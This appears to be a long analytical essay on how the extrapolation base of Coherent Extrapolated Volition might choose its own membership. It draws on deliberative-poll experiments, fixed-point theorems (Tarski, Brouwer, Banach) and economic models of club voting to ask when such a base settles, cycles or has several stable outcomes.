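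Researchers combined the answers into a single left–right scale, and found that people at more conservative tables tended to end the day more conservative, while those at more liberal tables tended to end it more liberal. The effect was large, and about the same for liberals, moderates and conservatives. The researchers didn't find the Boulder pattern, in which people surrounded by their own side become especially extreme. People who thought their table's discussion was well informed were the most willing to accept policies that went against their earlier leanings.

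One experiment found that people's views shifted depending on their randomly assigned table, and the other did not. Part of the reason may be statistical. A single survey answer is a noisy measure of what somebody thinks, so a test that takes one question at a time can miss a modest shift that shows up when several questions are combined. Another possible reason is that the budget meetings spent the whole day on one subject. Neither explanation is established, and it would be a mistake to rely on one experiment and ignore the other. Together they suggest that careful moderation and balanced information prevent runaway polarization, but don't reliably stop people's views from depending on who else is at their table.

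Even a small effect of group composition on how members vote can change the result when the vote is close. If 51% of a base favours admitting chimpanzees, a three-point drop in support reverses the result, but the same drop would make no difference if 70% were in favour. So the theorems could give the right answer about most proposed members and the wrong one about those on whom the base is closely divided.

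### From an afternoon to unlimited reflection

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection "full-consideration" attitudes. These are close to an extrapolated volition, and deliberation is supposed to move people towards them. The title refers to the worry that group dynamics instead make people's views more alike or more extreme.

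Information can move people a long way. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40% at a deliberative event described by the political scientist James Fishkin. Fishkin says many of the Republicans had worried about unpaid taxes and crime, and learned that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. If he's right about the cause, an AI could produce the same change by telling people the facts, whoever they were sitting with. But the 39-point fall doesn't show whether a room of only Republicans, given the same briefing, would have moved as far.

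If mixed groups only made people more careful, the effect of group composition would also shrink under idealization, because the extrapolated person has plenty of time to be careful on her own. But affection, like Ann's for Ben, and the wish for approval could persist no matter how much people learned.

More time to deliberate could either reduce polarization or increase it. With a thousand years to talk, the liberals of Boulder might get bored of their own arguments and start reading conservatives, or they might move further left. Sunstein (2009) argues that in groups cut off from outsiders, members learn to discredit what outsiders say, so they keep polarizing as long as they keep talking. His argument depends on that isolation, which an AI could end by making sure everyone hears the best opposing case. Getting them to trust the person presenting it would be harder, unless idealization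 also corrects whom they trust.

An experiment that lasts a day can't show whether groups that have moved apart would eventually converge, or whether groups that still agree would later diverge. So these experiments can't establish how much an extrapolated volition would depend on who deliberates together. They do give us a reason not to assume that group composition has no effect, and some idea of the mechanisms that an extrapolation would have to neutralize to remove that effect.

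Another difference between these experiments and a change in the base is that jurors deliberate and vote with the same people. Participants in a deliberative poll talk with each other but don't vote jointly, so the polls are closer to changing the interaction set while holding the base fixed. A mixed jury changes both at once. The written ballots in Michigan come closest to testing the effect of merely knowing who else will have a say, and the White jurors' opinions did shift there. But those jurors also knew they were about to discuss the case with those people in person.

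None of these groups voted on its own membership, either. The immigration question comes closest, since it is about who gets to stay in a community, but the people answering it weren't choosing who would join their own group. In a more direct experiment, researchers would privately ask members whether to admit a particular candidate, seat the candidate with some of the groups at random, give everyone the same facts about the candidate, and ask again. If groups with and without the candidate still answered differently despite having all the same facts and arguments, missing information would be a much less plausible explanation for Ann's two rankings.

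## When a base would choose itself: existence, multiplicity and cycles

If members can change each other's views even slightly, a base might vote to admit someone and then vote to remove them. Bases of two very different sizes might also each choose to keep their own membership. To find out whether the membership settles, and where, we have to compare the choices that every possible base would make. The mathematics for doing this is older than CEV and doesn't require anyone's preferences to stay fixed.

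### The revision map

Suppose only finitely many individuals could ever be in the base. The *revision map*, *F*, takes each base *B* to the base *F*(*B*) that its members' extrapolated volitions would choose under a stated rule, such as a majority vote on each candidate. A base *B* is *self-endorsing* if it is a fixed point of *F*, meaning that *F*(*B*) = *B*.

To work out *F*(*B*), we must settle how the AI extrapolates the members, whom it extrapolates them with, and how it counts their votes. This makes the map general enough to cover both ordinary club members and people like Ann, whose ranking depends on who else is included. But we know nothing about *F* until someone works out its values one base at a time. Ten candidates form 1,024 possible bases, including the empty one, and each further candidate doubles the number.

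Because the number of bases is finite, applying *F* repeatedly must eventually lead to a base that has already come up, and from then on the sequence repeats. So every starting base leads either to a self-endorsing base or into a cycle. This could take a great many steps, because the number of bases that the roughly eight billion living humans could form has about 2.4 billion digits.

Yudkowsky considers a similar process. He says an order of evaluation can't be recursive but can "iterate into a steady state". For example, you can't find out what wisdom is by asking what you'd think it was if you were already wise. But you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the version of you who is wiser by that definition the same question, and so on. He doesn't show that the answers ever stop changing. He is also discussing definitions, so applying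 the idea to membership extends what he wrote.

In his version, each round starts from the person the last round produced, and the AI keeps track of how far that person has moved from the original. The revision map is simpler because it assumes that the AI starts again from the real Ann each time, so only the current membership matters. If the AI carried Ann's growth forward instead, removing Ben wouldn't bring back the Ann who had wanted to include him, because she would remember why she removed him. A steady state would then have to specify how far everyone had grown as well as who was a member.

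### A base that never settles

Ann wants Ben in the base only while he is outside it, and once he's in, he wants to stay. That makes the vote on removing him a tie, so suppose Ann, as the founder, has the casting vote. Then

*F*({Ann}) = {Ann, Ben} and *F*({Ann, Ben}) = {Ann}.

No base that contains Ann endorses itself. If Ben would also add Ann when he is the only member, then no non-empty base endorses itself.

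Ann decides both times, so no single fixed ranking could produce this. If she had a fixed ranking without ties, she would immediately choose her favourite among the groups that leave her in charge, and keep it.

When different people are in charge at different stages, though, a cycle doesn't prove that anyone's preferences have changed. In the voting literature, the closest thing to the revision map is in Ballester and García-Lapresta's *A recursive group decision making procedure for choosing qualified individuals*. Everyone in a society rates everyone else between 0 and 1, and these ratings don't change. A rule combines the ratings, and the people whose combined rating reaches a threshold form the next group. Only that group's ratings count in the following round. Ballester and García-Lapresta look for a stable group, whose members would select "themselves, and only themselves".

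Ballester and García-Lapresta construct a cycle, which I simplify here. Ann thinks that she, Ben, Carla and Dora should all have a vote. The other three each think that only Ann should. If Ann is the only voter, she lets everybody in. The four then take a majority vote on each person and vote out everyone except Ann, three to one. Ann, alone again, lets them all back in, though nobody has changed their mind. According to Ballester and García-Lapresta, such cycles can occur under any rule in the family they study that ignores the most favourable rating at some group size, as a median does.

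Cycling may not happen often. They also work through an invented society of ten people, with five ways of combining ratings and six thresholds. Of the 30 cases, 22 settle at the first selection, seven settle within two more rounds, and one cycles. In the case that cycles, a candidate needs a rating of at least 0.6 from every other member of the group. Only one person achieves this, and that person rates eight of the other nine at 0.6 or more, so the group alternates between one member and nine. But this is a single set of ratings, and the raters mostly agree about who is good, so it is weak evidence of how common cycles would be in a society with real enemies in it. In two of the cases that settle, nobody qualifies, and the resulting empty base is a fixed point but of little use to an AI.

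Economists who study clubs often rule out cycles. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, for instance, assume *acyclicity*, meaning that no chain of changes, each approved by those then in power, leads back to its start. The example of Ann and Ben violates this assumption because two such changes lead back to the start.

An AI could deal with Ann and Ben by stopping after a fixed number of rounds, but then Ben's vote would depend on whether the number was odd or even. Ann's wish about Ben is muddled, like the wish for the banana. When there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to refuse to guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He would let it try another order of evaluation first, as long as it chose from a very short list and didn't force an answer. In Ann's case, the AI might extrapolate her both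 with and without Ben before asking her about his vote. If that failed too, it would have to conclude that Ann couldn't be said to want anything here.

### More than one base that chooses itself

A different founder, *a*, has two possible companions, *b* and *c*. Left alone, *a* is content to be the only one who decides. With *b*, *c* or both present, *a* comes to think that all three should have a say, and the others agree.

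| Present base | Base it would choose |
|---|---|
| {*a*} | {*a*} |
| {*a*, *b*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
| {*a*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |

Both {*a*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} are self-endorsing, so the membership always settles, but the result depends on the starting base. If the programmer includes *b* at the outset, the base will permanently have three members; otherwise it will permanently contain only *a*, who will never see a reason to change it. The chimpanzees might be in the same position as *b* and *c*.

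Yudkowsky thought something like this was possible. He says that different starting definitions of volition may fall into different "self-consistent attractors", or may all lead to much the same place. (An attractor is a state that a process moves towards from nearby starting points.) He suggests that CEV could survey the possible endpoints to see whether humane philosophers would find one of them obviously best. If several are acceptable and each is best by its own standard, his reaction is "okay. Whatever", provided we end up somewhere nice to live.

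A remark of his that LessWrong quotes is more cautious. Where there are multiple attractors, Yudkowsky says there, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". That's good advice about many things, but it is hard to follow when the attractors are memberships. While the AI holds the avenues open, *b* either has a vote or doesn't. The best it could do is probably to count only *a* for the time being, and refuse to do anything for *a* that would make a later vote worthless to *b* and *c*. And the survey of endpoints has a similar difficulty, since the AI has to decide whose opinion of the endpoints to ask for. (Whether a base's approval of itself counts in its favour at all is a separate, moral question.)

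### When larger bases include everyone that smaller ones would

A self-endorsing base is guaranteed to exist if the revision map is *increasing*, meaning that adding members to a base never causes it to leave out somebody it would otherwise have included. Formally, whenever *A* is part of *B*, everyone in *F*(*A*) is also in *F*(*B*). Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that every increasing map on a *complete lattice* has a smallest and a largest fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every set of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, and the subsets of a population form one. He and Knaster had already proved a version for subsets in 1927.

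For a finite population, the proof is short enough to give here.

1. Start with the base *N* that contains everyone. *F*(*N*) must be part of *N*, because there's nobody else to choose.
2. Since *F*(*N*) is part of *N* and the map is increasing, *F*(*F*(*N*)) is part of *F*(*N*). The same goes for every later round, so the base only ever loses people.
3. It can't lose people forever. With *n* individuals it must stop after at most *n* rounds, and the base at which it stops is self-endorsing.
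4. Any other self-endorsing base *B* is part of *N*. Apply *F* to both, and *B* is still *B*, so it is also part of *F*(*N*), and of every base after that. The final base therefore contains all the others.

Starting with nobody and adding people gives the smallest one in the same way. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) proves the general theorem by iteration, where the rounds may have to continue even after infinitely many steps.

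The founder *a* meets the condition. Among the bases that contain *a*, the smallest self-endorsing one is {*a*} and the largest is {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Ann doesn't meet it, because she would include Ben when she is alone in the base but not once he has joined her.

Even if larger bases always choose at least as many people as smaller ones, there may be no base that would choose itself. Suppose Ann alone would choose only Ben, Ben alone would choose only Ann, the two together would choose only Ben, and an empty base defaults to Ann. Every base then chooses exactly one person, so the condition holds, but no base chooses itself.

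The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the process reaches a self-endorsing base from every starting point. If we change the example so that Ann and Ben together would keep both of them, and the empty base stays empty, the map is increasing, and both the full base and the empty one endorse themselves. But if the process starts with Ann alone, she hands over to Ben, who hands back to Ann, and so on forever. For CEV, which would start from living humans, it matters whether the first vote removes anyone. If it only adds members, and the map is increasing, the base can only grow from then on and must settle. If the first vote admits the chimpanzees and expels a few humans, Tarski's theorem doesn't guarantee that the base will ever settle.

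Some voting rules are increasing as long as nobody's opinions change. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (2022) describes two such rules from *group identification*, the branch of social choice theory in which individuals judge which of them, themselves included, qualify for some label. One rule starts with the people whom everybody considers qualified, and the other with the people who consider themselves qualified. Each then keeps adding anyone whom a current member considers qualified until there's no one left to add. Rules like these always settle, but they are very permissive. If just one member considers Dora qualified, she joins and can bring in Emil, who can then bring in everyone he considers qualified.

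More generally, a rule is increasing if a candidate needs some fixed *number* of approvals, because extra members can add approvals but can't take any away. A rule that requires a *share* of the votes may not be increasing, because extra members can lower a candidate's share. If Ann likes Ben but Carla and Dora don't, Ben gets in when Ann decides alone but loses by two votes to one when all three vote. Majority rule therefore fails Tarski's condition even for people whose opinions never change.

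For rules that average the ratings, Ballester and García-Lapresta work out exactly which thresholds guarantee that their process settles, whatever people think of each other. Their condition implies that in a group of five, a sitting member must be able to stay with an average rating of 0.25 from the other four, so one wholehearted supporter must be enough even if the other three give the person zero. The same problem arises in their paper *A model of elitist qualification*, where each elite chooses the next, and the main results again establish when the sequence converges.

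These guarantees are for the worst case, and a map can break Tarski's condition and still have a self-endorsing base. If the nice 20% in Yudkowsky's bad scenario were the whole base, they might well include everybody, while the full base excludes that 20%. In that case, a small base would include people whom a larger one leaves out, so the map isn't increasing. But the selfish 80% would presumably choose themselves as the base, which would make that base self-endorsing.

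### When inclusion breeds exclusion

Now suppose that enlarging a base never adds anyone to the set of people it chooses, and may remove some. Perhaps a few founders would feel uneasy about holding so much power and want to share it with everyone, while a base of billions would feel entitled to its position and find newcomers a nuisance. In symbols, if *A* is part of *B*, then *F*(*B*) is part of *F*(*A*).

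A single round of this reverses the order, and a second round reverses it again, so the two rounds together form an increasing map. By Tarski's theorem, there is a smallest base *L* and a largest base *M* that come back after two rounds, and *F* turns each into the other. If *L* and *M* are the same, that base endorses itself and is the only one that does. If they're different, the membership can swing between them forever. There may also be self-endorsing bases in between, but none of them can contain another. If *A* were part of a larger *B* and both endorsed themselves, then *B*, which is *F*(*B*), would have to be part of *F*(*A*), which is *A*, even though *B* is larger.

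For Ann and Ben, considering only the bases that contain Ann, *L* is {Ann} and *M* is {Ann, Ben}. An AI could use *L* and *M* even when no base endorses itself. Everyone in *L* is a member at both extremes, and nobody outside *M* is a member at either, so only the people in *M* but not *L* are in dispute. The AI could act where *L* and *M* would give it the same instructions and hold off elsewhere. This is at least in the spirit of leaving options open where volitions diverge, but if *L* is tiny and *M* is nearly everyone, they may not agree on much.

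### Fractions of a vote

Ann's problem with Ben might go away if he could have half a vote. Several models of group membership already allow degrees. In *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems* (2019), each agent rates how far every agent belongs to a group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and these ratings determine everyone's degree of membership. *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment* (2014) weights each person's grading of others by that person's own grade, which in turn depends on how others grade them. The grades therefore have to solve a fixed-point equation, much as in Google's PageRank method for ranking web pages. *Estimating qualifications in a self-evaluating group* credits Gutjahr (1994) with the idea of replacing yes-or-no judgements with ratings on a scale to make it more likely that a fixed point exists.

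To see why a scale helps, let *p* be the weight of the chimpanzees' votes, from 0 (they don't count) to 1 (they count as much as humans). Let *g*(*p*) be the weight the base would choose for them if their present weight were *p*. The base endorses *p* if *g*(*p*) = *p*. The maps below are made up to show what can happen.

| Weight the base would choose, *g*(*p*) | Self-endorsing weights | What happens from *p* = 0.45 |
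|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.6*p* | 0.5 | Approaches 0.5 |
| 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | Falls to 0 |
| 1 − *p* | 0.5 | Alternates between 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 1 if *p* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | Alternates between 1 and 0 |

With the first map, the chimpanzees' present weight has only a moderate influence on the weight that the base chooses for them. If two copies of the process start at different weights, each round shrinks the gap between them to 60% of what it was. From 0, the weight goes to 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392. From 1, it goes to 0.8, 0.68 and 0.608. After ten rounds, both are within about 0.003 of 0.5. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks every distance by at least some fixed proportion has exactly one fixed point, and repeated rounds approach it from any starting point. An AI with a revision map like this therefore wouldn't need to choose its starting weight carefully.

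The second map gives the chance, 3*p*² − 2*p*³, that at least two of three people say yes when each does so independently with probability *p*. The vote amplifies whichever way people already lean. From 0.45, the weight falls to 0.425, then 0.389, and is below 0.02 by the seventh round. From 0.55, it climbs above 0.98 in the same time. A weight of 0.5 reproduces itself but is unstable, so in practice the chimpanzees end up with either no vote or a full one.

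Each of the first three maps has a self-endorsing weight, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem explains why. The graph of *g* is a curve from the left side of a square to the right side, and *g*(*p*) = *p* wherever it meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and finishes on or below it, so if you can draw it without lifting your pen, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any number of individuals, each with their own weight, as long as the chosen weights change continuously with the present ones. The theorem doesn't establish how many fixed points there are, how to find one, or whether repeated rounds would lead to one.

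The third map has a fixed point, but applying the map repeatedly may not reach it. The map could describe Ann and Ben if Ann would give Ben a full vote when he had none, no vote when he had a full one, and a proportionate share in between. If Ben had half a vote, Ann would give him half a vote, so that is the fixed point. But if the AI starts with no vote for Ben and applies the map round by round, it alternates between no vote and a full vote, as before. To find the fixed point, it would have to solve the equation directly or move only part of the way toward the map's output each round.

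The last map has no fixed point because its curve jumps down over the diagonal. Tarski showed that a function on an interval has a fixed point if all its jumps are upward, even if it falls smoothly between them. So a base would have some self-endorsing weight if its enthusiasm for the chimpanzees faded gradually as they gained influence, or if it suddenly warmed to them. A base that suddenly turned against them might have none.

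### Spread, muddle and the conditions of the theorems

Muddle is the main reason to doubt that a real revision map would be increasing. If the map is increasing and a base would admit Ben, then the same base with Ben added must want to keep him. So nobody can be thrown out solely because they were let in. A single exception would break the condition, and among billions of people and an unknown number of animals, it would be surprising if there were none. But if Ben were the exception and nobody else's place depended on his, the AI could leave him aside and apply the theorem to the rest.

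Continuity seems more plausible, at least at first. Yudkowsky describes the components of coherence as "quantitative, not qualitative". If the AI gave the chimpanzees a weight equal to their share of the base's support, small changes in support would lead to small changes in weight.

A yes-or-no vote spoils this because its result can't change smoothly. With spread, the result is uncertain and the probability of passing can change smoothly, but the change gets steeper as the electorate grows. With three independent voters, increasing everyone's chance of saying yes from 50% to 51% raises the chance of a majority by about 1.5 percentage points. With 101 voters it raises it by about 8 points, and with billions it raises it from 50% to nearly 100%. The curve is still continuous, so Brouwer's theorem still holds. But if the curve slopes upward, the self-endorsing weight in the middle is too unstable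 for anyone to stay on, and if it slopes downward, the process behaves much like the last map in the table. There may also be a real jump at zero, if people are changed by whether the chimpanzees count at all.

Yudkowsky hopes that populations will be easier to predict than individuals. An AI might be unable to predict how Fred would vote and still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something. That uncertainty doesn't affect the revision map, since the result is the same anywhere in the range. Uncertainty matters more when the vote is close or there are many rounds. If each round is 99% predictable and the errors are independent, ten rounds are about 90% predictable and a hundred are about 37%. With a map like 3*p*² − 2*p*³, an AI that knew only that the chimpanzees' present weight was between 0.45 and 0.55 couldn't predict whether they would end up with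 a full vote or none.

The natural precaution is to change the base only if the AI can predict that its members would change it. On Arbital, too, the AI acts only to the extent that most extrapolated people would *predictably* want the same thing. This precaution would make cycles rarer, since an uncertain vote could no longer remove anyone. But it would also add a new kind of fixed point, where the base stays the same because its members are too muddled about every possible change for the AI to act. The revision map returns *B* both then and when the members want to keep the base as it is, so the AI would have to look at the votes to tell deadlock from approval.

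## Stability results for groups that vote in new members

Members who look ahead may leave a base unchanged even though most of them would like to add somebody. Ann and Ben turned Dora away from the chess club because she would have helped Carla vote in Emil. Economists have proved general results about this kind of caution, including when a club stops changing and why. Their proofs show which of these results depend on fixed preferences.

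### When one vote is enough to join

In the model by Barberà and colleagues, a society has fixed founders and candidates and lasts for a known number of periods. At the start of each period, members vote for as many candidates as they like, and a single vote gets a candidate in. Members never leave and can't be expelled. In the simplest version, each member regards everyone else as either a friend or an enemy, and this never changes. A period with a friend is worth 1, and a period with an enemy is worth −(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number that breaks ties.

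This society always has at least one equilibrium, meaning a set of voting plans in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If there are two or more founders, one equilibrium is for all of them to vote for every candidate, including their enemies. No founder gains by withholding a vote, because the others' votes let everyone in anyway. The argument doesn't depend on what anybody wants, so it still works if the founders' opinions change with every arrival.

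A lone founder's vote does matter. In the corresponding equilibrium, she knows that everybody else will join as soon as there is a second voter. If she has more friends than enemies, she admits her friends at once. Otherwise, she waits until the last period. This result also holds if being in a group changes people, because she chooses while she is still alone.

But this equilibrium would be little use to an AI. The founders vote for people they can't stand only because their votes make no difference. If Ann doesn't want Emil in the base, an AI that extrapolates her volition should count her as a no. Majority rule has the same problem. If three members all vote for every candidate, or all vote for none, no single member can change the result. Both are equilibria whatever the members think of the candidates, so neither helps to predict which base would emerge. Barberà and colleagues also point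 out that equilibria in which everybody votes alike usually fail a stricter test, called perfection, which requires that the votes still make sense if other people occasionally vote by mistake.

The results about looking ahead are more informative. In one example, a lone founder has five friends and the society lasts four periods. Each friend likes one other person, a protégé. The protégés like only Dora, Dora likes only Emil, and Emil likes nobody. Apart from these likes, everyone dislikes everyone else.

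If the founder admits her five friends straight away, they bring in their protégés in the second period. They can do this safely because the protégés won't admit Dora until the last period. Admitting her sooner would give her time to bring in Emil, whom the protégés dislike.

The founder can prevent this by admitting Emil herself. The protégés would then have no reason to fear Dora and would admit her immediately. The five friends don't want Dora, so they keep their protégés out until the last period. The table compares three plans, counting one person's company for one period as one unit.

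| Founder's plan | Units with friends | Units with enemies | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit friends in period 1 | 20 | 16 | 4 − 16ε |
| Admit friends in period 2 | 15 | 5 | 10 − 5ε |
| Admit friends and Emil in period 1 | 20 | 9 | 11 − 9ε |

As long as ε is below 1/4, she does best by admitting an enemy whom nobody else could have forced on her.

The founder has to predict how the others will vote later to choose this plan. She could do that even if their volitions were going to change, as long as she knew how they would change. Barberà and colleagues construct equilibria backwards from the votes in the last period, and we could use whatever opinions people would hold by then. With two or more voters, each step requires a set of candidates that no voter would want to enlarge, and the set of all candidates always qualifies.

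Changes in the founder's own volition cause more trouble. Her total of 11 − 9ε is the sum of her payoffs over four periods, all measured by her initial preferences. If a period with her friends made her fond of their protégés, she would vote them in during the second period and ruin her plan. The plan works only if she judges later periods by those initial preferences and can count on her later self to vote by them too.

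Even with fixed feelings, the plan would have no point if the AI ran through every round before acting, because all that admitting Emil buys the founder is more time with her friends. If only the final base matters, she should wait for the last round and admit her friends then, when they no longer have a vote to use. (CEV has no announced last round, so she might not know when that was.)

When a group has several founders, one founder's decision to admit friends can lead the others to do the same. Barberà and colleagues describe a society of three founders that lasts two periods. The third founder has four friends, who would bring in three of her enemies, and she thinks that's worth it. The second founder has two friends, who would bring in three of his enemies. That had seemed too many, but two of them are now coming anyway, so he admits his friends too. The first founder has only one friend,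 who would bring in three enemies, but all three are now coming regardless, so the first founder has no reason to wait to admit that friend.

Ignoring ε, the three founders end up with −14, −10 and −2. If they had all waited until the second period to invite their friends, they would have had −5, −3 and 1.

Barberà and colleagues prove that in two-period societies without ties, where feelings about individuals add up, this snowball produces the same final list whichever founder starts it. The more people are already coming, the fewer new enemies a friend can bring, so a longer list never makes a founder less willing to add a friend, which is the same condition as in Tarski's theorem. The condition would fail if expecting Emil to join could make Ann unwilling to add Dora. A version for extrapolated volitions would need the extra premise that a longer list never makes anyone reject a candidate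 they would otherwise have added. Even when feelings are fixed, the lemma behind the result fails for societies that last longer than two periods.

### When people join in a fixed order

Roberts's *Dynamic voting in clubs* (2015, first circulated in 1999) allows expulsions and has no final period, but it assumes that people join and leave in a fixed order. A club of size *x* contains the first *x* people in that order, so it can grow only by adding the next people and shrink only by removing the last ones. Each period, the members choose the next size by majority vote.

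Roberts's main assumption concerns *u*(*x*, *i*), the benefit that person *i* gets from a period in which the club has size *x*. If *x* is larger than *y*, and *j* stands behind *i* in the queue, then

*u*(*x*, *j*) − *u*(*y*, *j*) > *u*(*x*, *i*) − *u*(*y*, *i*).

In words, people further back in the queue gain more from a larger club, or lose less. This is a strong form of *single crossing*. If you ask each person, from front to back, whether they prefer the larger of two club sizes, the answer changes at most once, from no to yes. Roberts's example is the eastward expansion of the European Union. If countries like to be near the centre of the Union, the more easterly ones join later and are keener on expanding further east.

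Under this assumption, Roberts proves that a voting equilibrium exists and that the majority always chooses what the median member wants. The club's size then moves in one direction until it stops, so it never cycles.

To see why, suppose a club of five shrank to three and later grew again. The median member of the club of three is second in the queue, and she must have preferred growing to staying at three. The median member of the club of five is third in the queue, so by single crossing he likes growth even more. He would therefore have had no reason to shrink the club to three. The same argument in reverse rules out growing and then shrinking back.

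In this argument, Roberts infers what the third person wants in a club of five from what the second person wants in a club of three. This works because each person's *u* is the same in every club. The inference can fail when volitions depend on membership. Suppose Ann, Ben, Carla, Dora and Emil stand in the queue in that order, and the base can contain either the first three or all five.

| Present base | Want a base of three | Want a base of five | Next base |
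|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Carla | Ann | Ben, Carla | All five |
| All five | Ann, Ben, Carla | Dora, Emil | Ann, Ben, Carla |

In each row, the people who want five come after the people who want three, so single crossing holds within each base. The membership still cycles forever, because Ben and Carla stop liking the newcomers once they have lived with them. A designer who checked for single crossing one base at a time would miss the cycle.

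If members vote one step at a time, a weaker condition than fixed preferences is enough to prevent such cycles. As the base grows, the size its median member wants must never fall. People's preferences can still change a great deal with the company they are in under this condition. The condition makes the revision map increasing, and in a queue an increasing map settles from every starting point, because no step can add some people while removing others. If people become nicer in company, as Yudkowsky hopes, and being nicer makes them more welcoming, that would help meet the condition.

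The assumption that members join and leave in a fixed order is harder to justify. Chimpanzees, Leo Szilard and people not yet born have no natural order, and the people in the base might want to admit any one of them without the others. Yudkowsky's selfish bloc would expel the nice people whatever their place in the order. Roberts's theorem doesn't cover either case.

His account of why clubs stop changing is still useful. In what he calls an *extrinsic* steady state, the median member likes the current size best. In an *intrinsic* steady state, the median member would prefer a different size but expects that moving to it would lead to something worse.

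Roberts gives an example of an intrinsic steady state, shown here with specific sizes. The median member of a club of ten, eleven or twelve wants a club of ten. The median member of a club of thirteen wants twelve, and each period she loses the square of the difference between the club's size and twelve. The median members of larger clubs want fifteen. If the club of thirteen stays as it is, its median member loses 1 per period. If it shrinks to twelve, she loses nothing for one period, but the club then shrinks to ten and she loses 4 every period after that. She therefore prefers to stay at thirteen if she values the next period at least a quarter as much as this one.

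Extrinsic steady states don't require fixed preferences. If the median member of a base ranks it above every other, given the preferences she has in that base, then by that ranking she can't do better than to keep it. As long as her view carries a majority, it doesn't matter what she would want in another base. The median member of the club of thirteen, by contrast, keeps the club as it is because of what she thinks now about a club of ten. If she expected to come to like a club of ten, she might or might not still resist it.

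Intrinsic steady states are also fragile. Suppose each person has a favourite club size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. Roberts shows that if the median member at an intrinsic steady state wants the club to grow, the club can settle there from a smaller size but never from a larger one. If an unexpected shock to people's circumstances dislodges the club, it grows, whatever the shock was. An AI that was slightly wrong about what people would come to want could therefore be badly wrong about whether such a base would last.

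### When there is no queue

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) covers constitutions, governments, and clubs of any composition. Its model has a finite set of *states*. Each state determines everyone's payoff and which groups of people, called *winning coalitions*, can force a change. For an extrapolation base under majority rule, each possible base is a state and its winning coalitions are its majorities. Any two winning coalitions in the same state must share a member, so that they can't pass opposite motions.

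Their best-known conclusion is that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful people prefer are unstable. A working paper with the same title, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), illustrates this with a monarchy ruled by an elite. The elite would be richer under a constitutional monarchy, because the middle class would feel secure enough to invest. But the middle class would then have the power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes even less than the current monarchy. A patient elite therefore refuses the reform, although both groups would be better off if the constitutional monarchy could last.

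Acemoglu and colleagues use one relation to find the stable states. State *y* *beats* state *x* at state *s* if the people who prefer *y* to *x* form a winning coalition in *s*. As an invented example, let *H* be the base of living humans, *C* the base that adds chimpanzees to *H*, and *M* the base that adds all other mammals to *C*. In *H*, most members rank *C* first, *H* second and *M* last. In *C*, a majority would move to *M*, and nobody wants to return to *H*. In *M*, a majority wants to stay.

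1. Look for a base that no other base beats by the votes of its own members. That is *M*, so *M* is stable.
2. Among the remaining bases, look for one that no other remaining base beats in the same way. That is *C*, because *H* doesn't beat it there. Then check whether *C* loses to a base already found to be stable. It loses to *M*, so *C* is unstable and leads to *M*.
3. Turn to *H*. Its members would prefer *C*, but *C* isn't stable. *M* is stable, but they don't want it. So *H* is stable.

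Members who didn't look ahead would go from *H* to *C* and then to *M*. Members who do look ahead stay at *H*.

The method assigns every state a destination, which may be the state itself. Acemoglu and colleagues derive it from three axioms. First, a state leads to a different destination only if a winning coalition prefers that destination. Second, a destination doesn't lead anywhere else. Third, a state doesn't lead to a destination if a winning coalition prefers some other stable state to both that destination and the original state. They prove that at least one such assignment exists, and that all such assignments have the same stable states.

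The proof requires two kinds of acyclicity. First, no chain of approved changes may lead back to its start, which rules out the case of Ann and Ben from the previous section. Second, majority preferences at a single base may not form a cycle, such as chimpanzees over dolphins, dolphins over elephants and elephants over chimpanzees as the next members. This second kind of cycle can occur even if nobody changes their mind.

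The existence proof depends less on fixed preferences than its set-up suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues give each person one payoff for each state, but the proof uses those payoffs only to determine which states beat others. The people with power in a given state make each of these comparisons from the standpoint of that state. The proof never requires comparing what a person wants in one base with what the same person wants in another.

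We can therefore replace Ann's fixed payoffs with *R*(Ann, *B*), her ranking when the base is *B*, and every line of the existence proof still works, as does the proof that the axioms single out one set of stable bases. A further result, that with an extra assumption a state's destination is unique apart from ties in everyone's payoffs, would need a new definition of a tie. But the central theorem still holds in full when volition depends on membership, provided both kinds of acyclicity hold.

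### Reasons to expect acyclicity

The usual reasons for expecting acyclicity carry over less well. Acemoglu and colleagues show that both kinds of acyclicity hold if the states lie on a line, preferences satisfy single crossing, and the median voter moves along the line in the same direction as the state. The part of their proof about circles at a single base uses only the median voter's ranking in that base, so it still works if single crossing holds in each base separately. The part about chains infers the preferences of one base's median voter from those of another's, and that inference can fail, as in the example with Ben and Carla.

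They also show that both kinds hold if every voter has a favourite point on the line and likes states less the further they are from it, and if any winning coalition in one state shares a member with any winning coalition in another. This proof also relies on people keeping the same favourite from one state to the next.

A different argument rules out cycles in coalitions that fight over power. In another example, each member of a ruling coalition receives a share of the spoils in proportion to his power, and outsiders receive nothing. A member gains from a change only if he stays in and the coalition's total power falls. Every approved change therefore lowers the total, so the coalition can never return to an earlier membership. Extrapolated people who wanted only a larger share of influence, regardless of who else was included, would satisfy this condition, and the process would settle.

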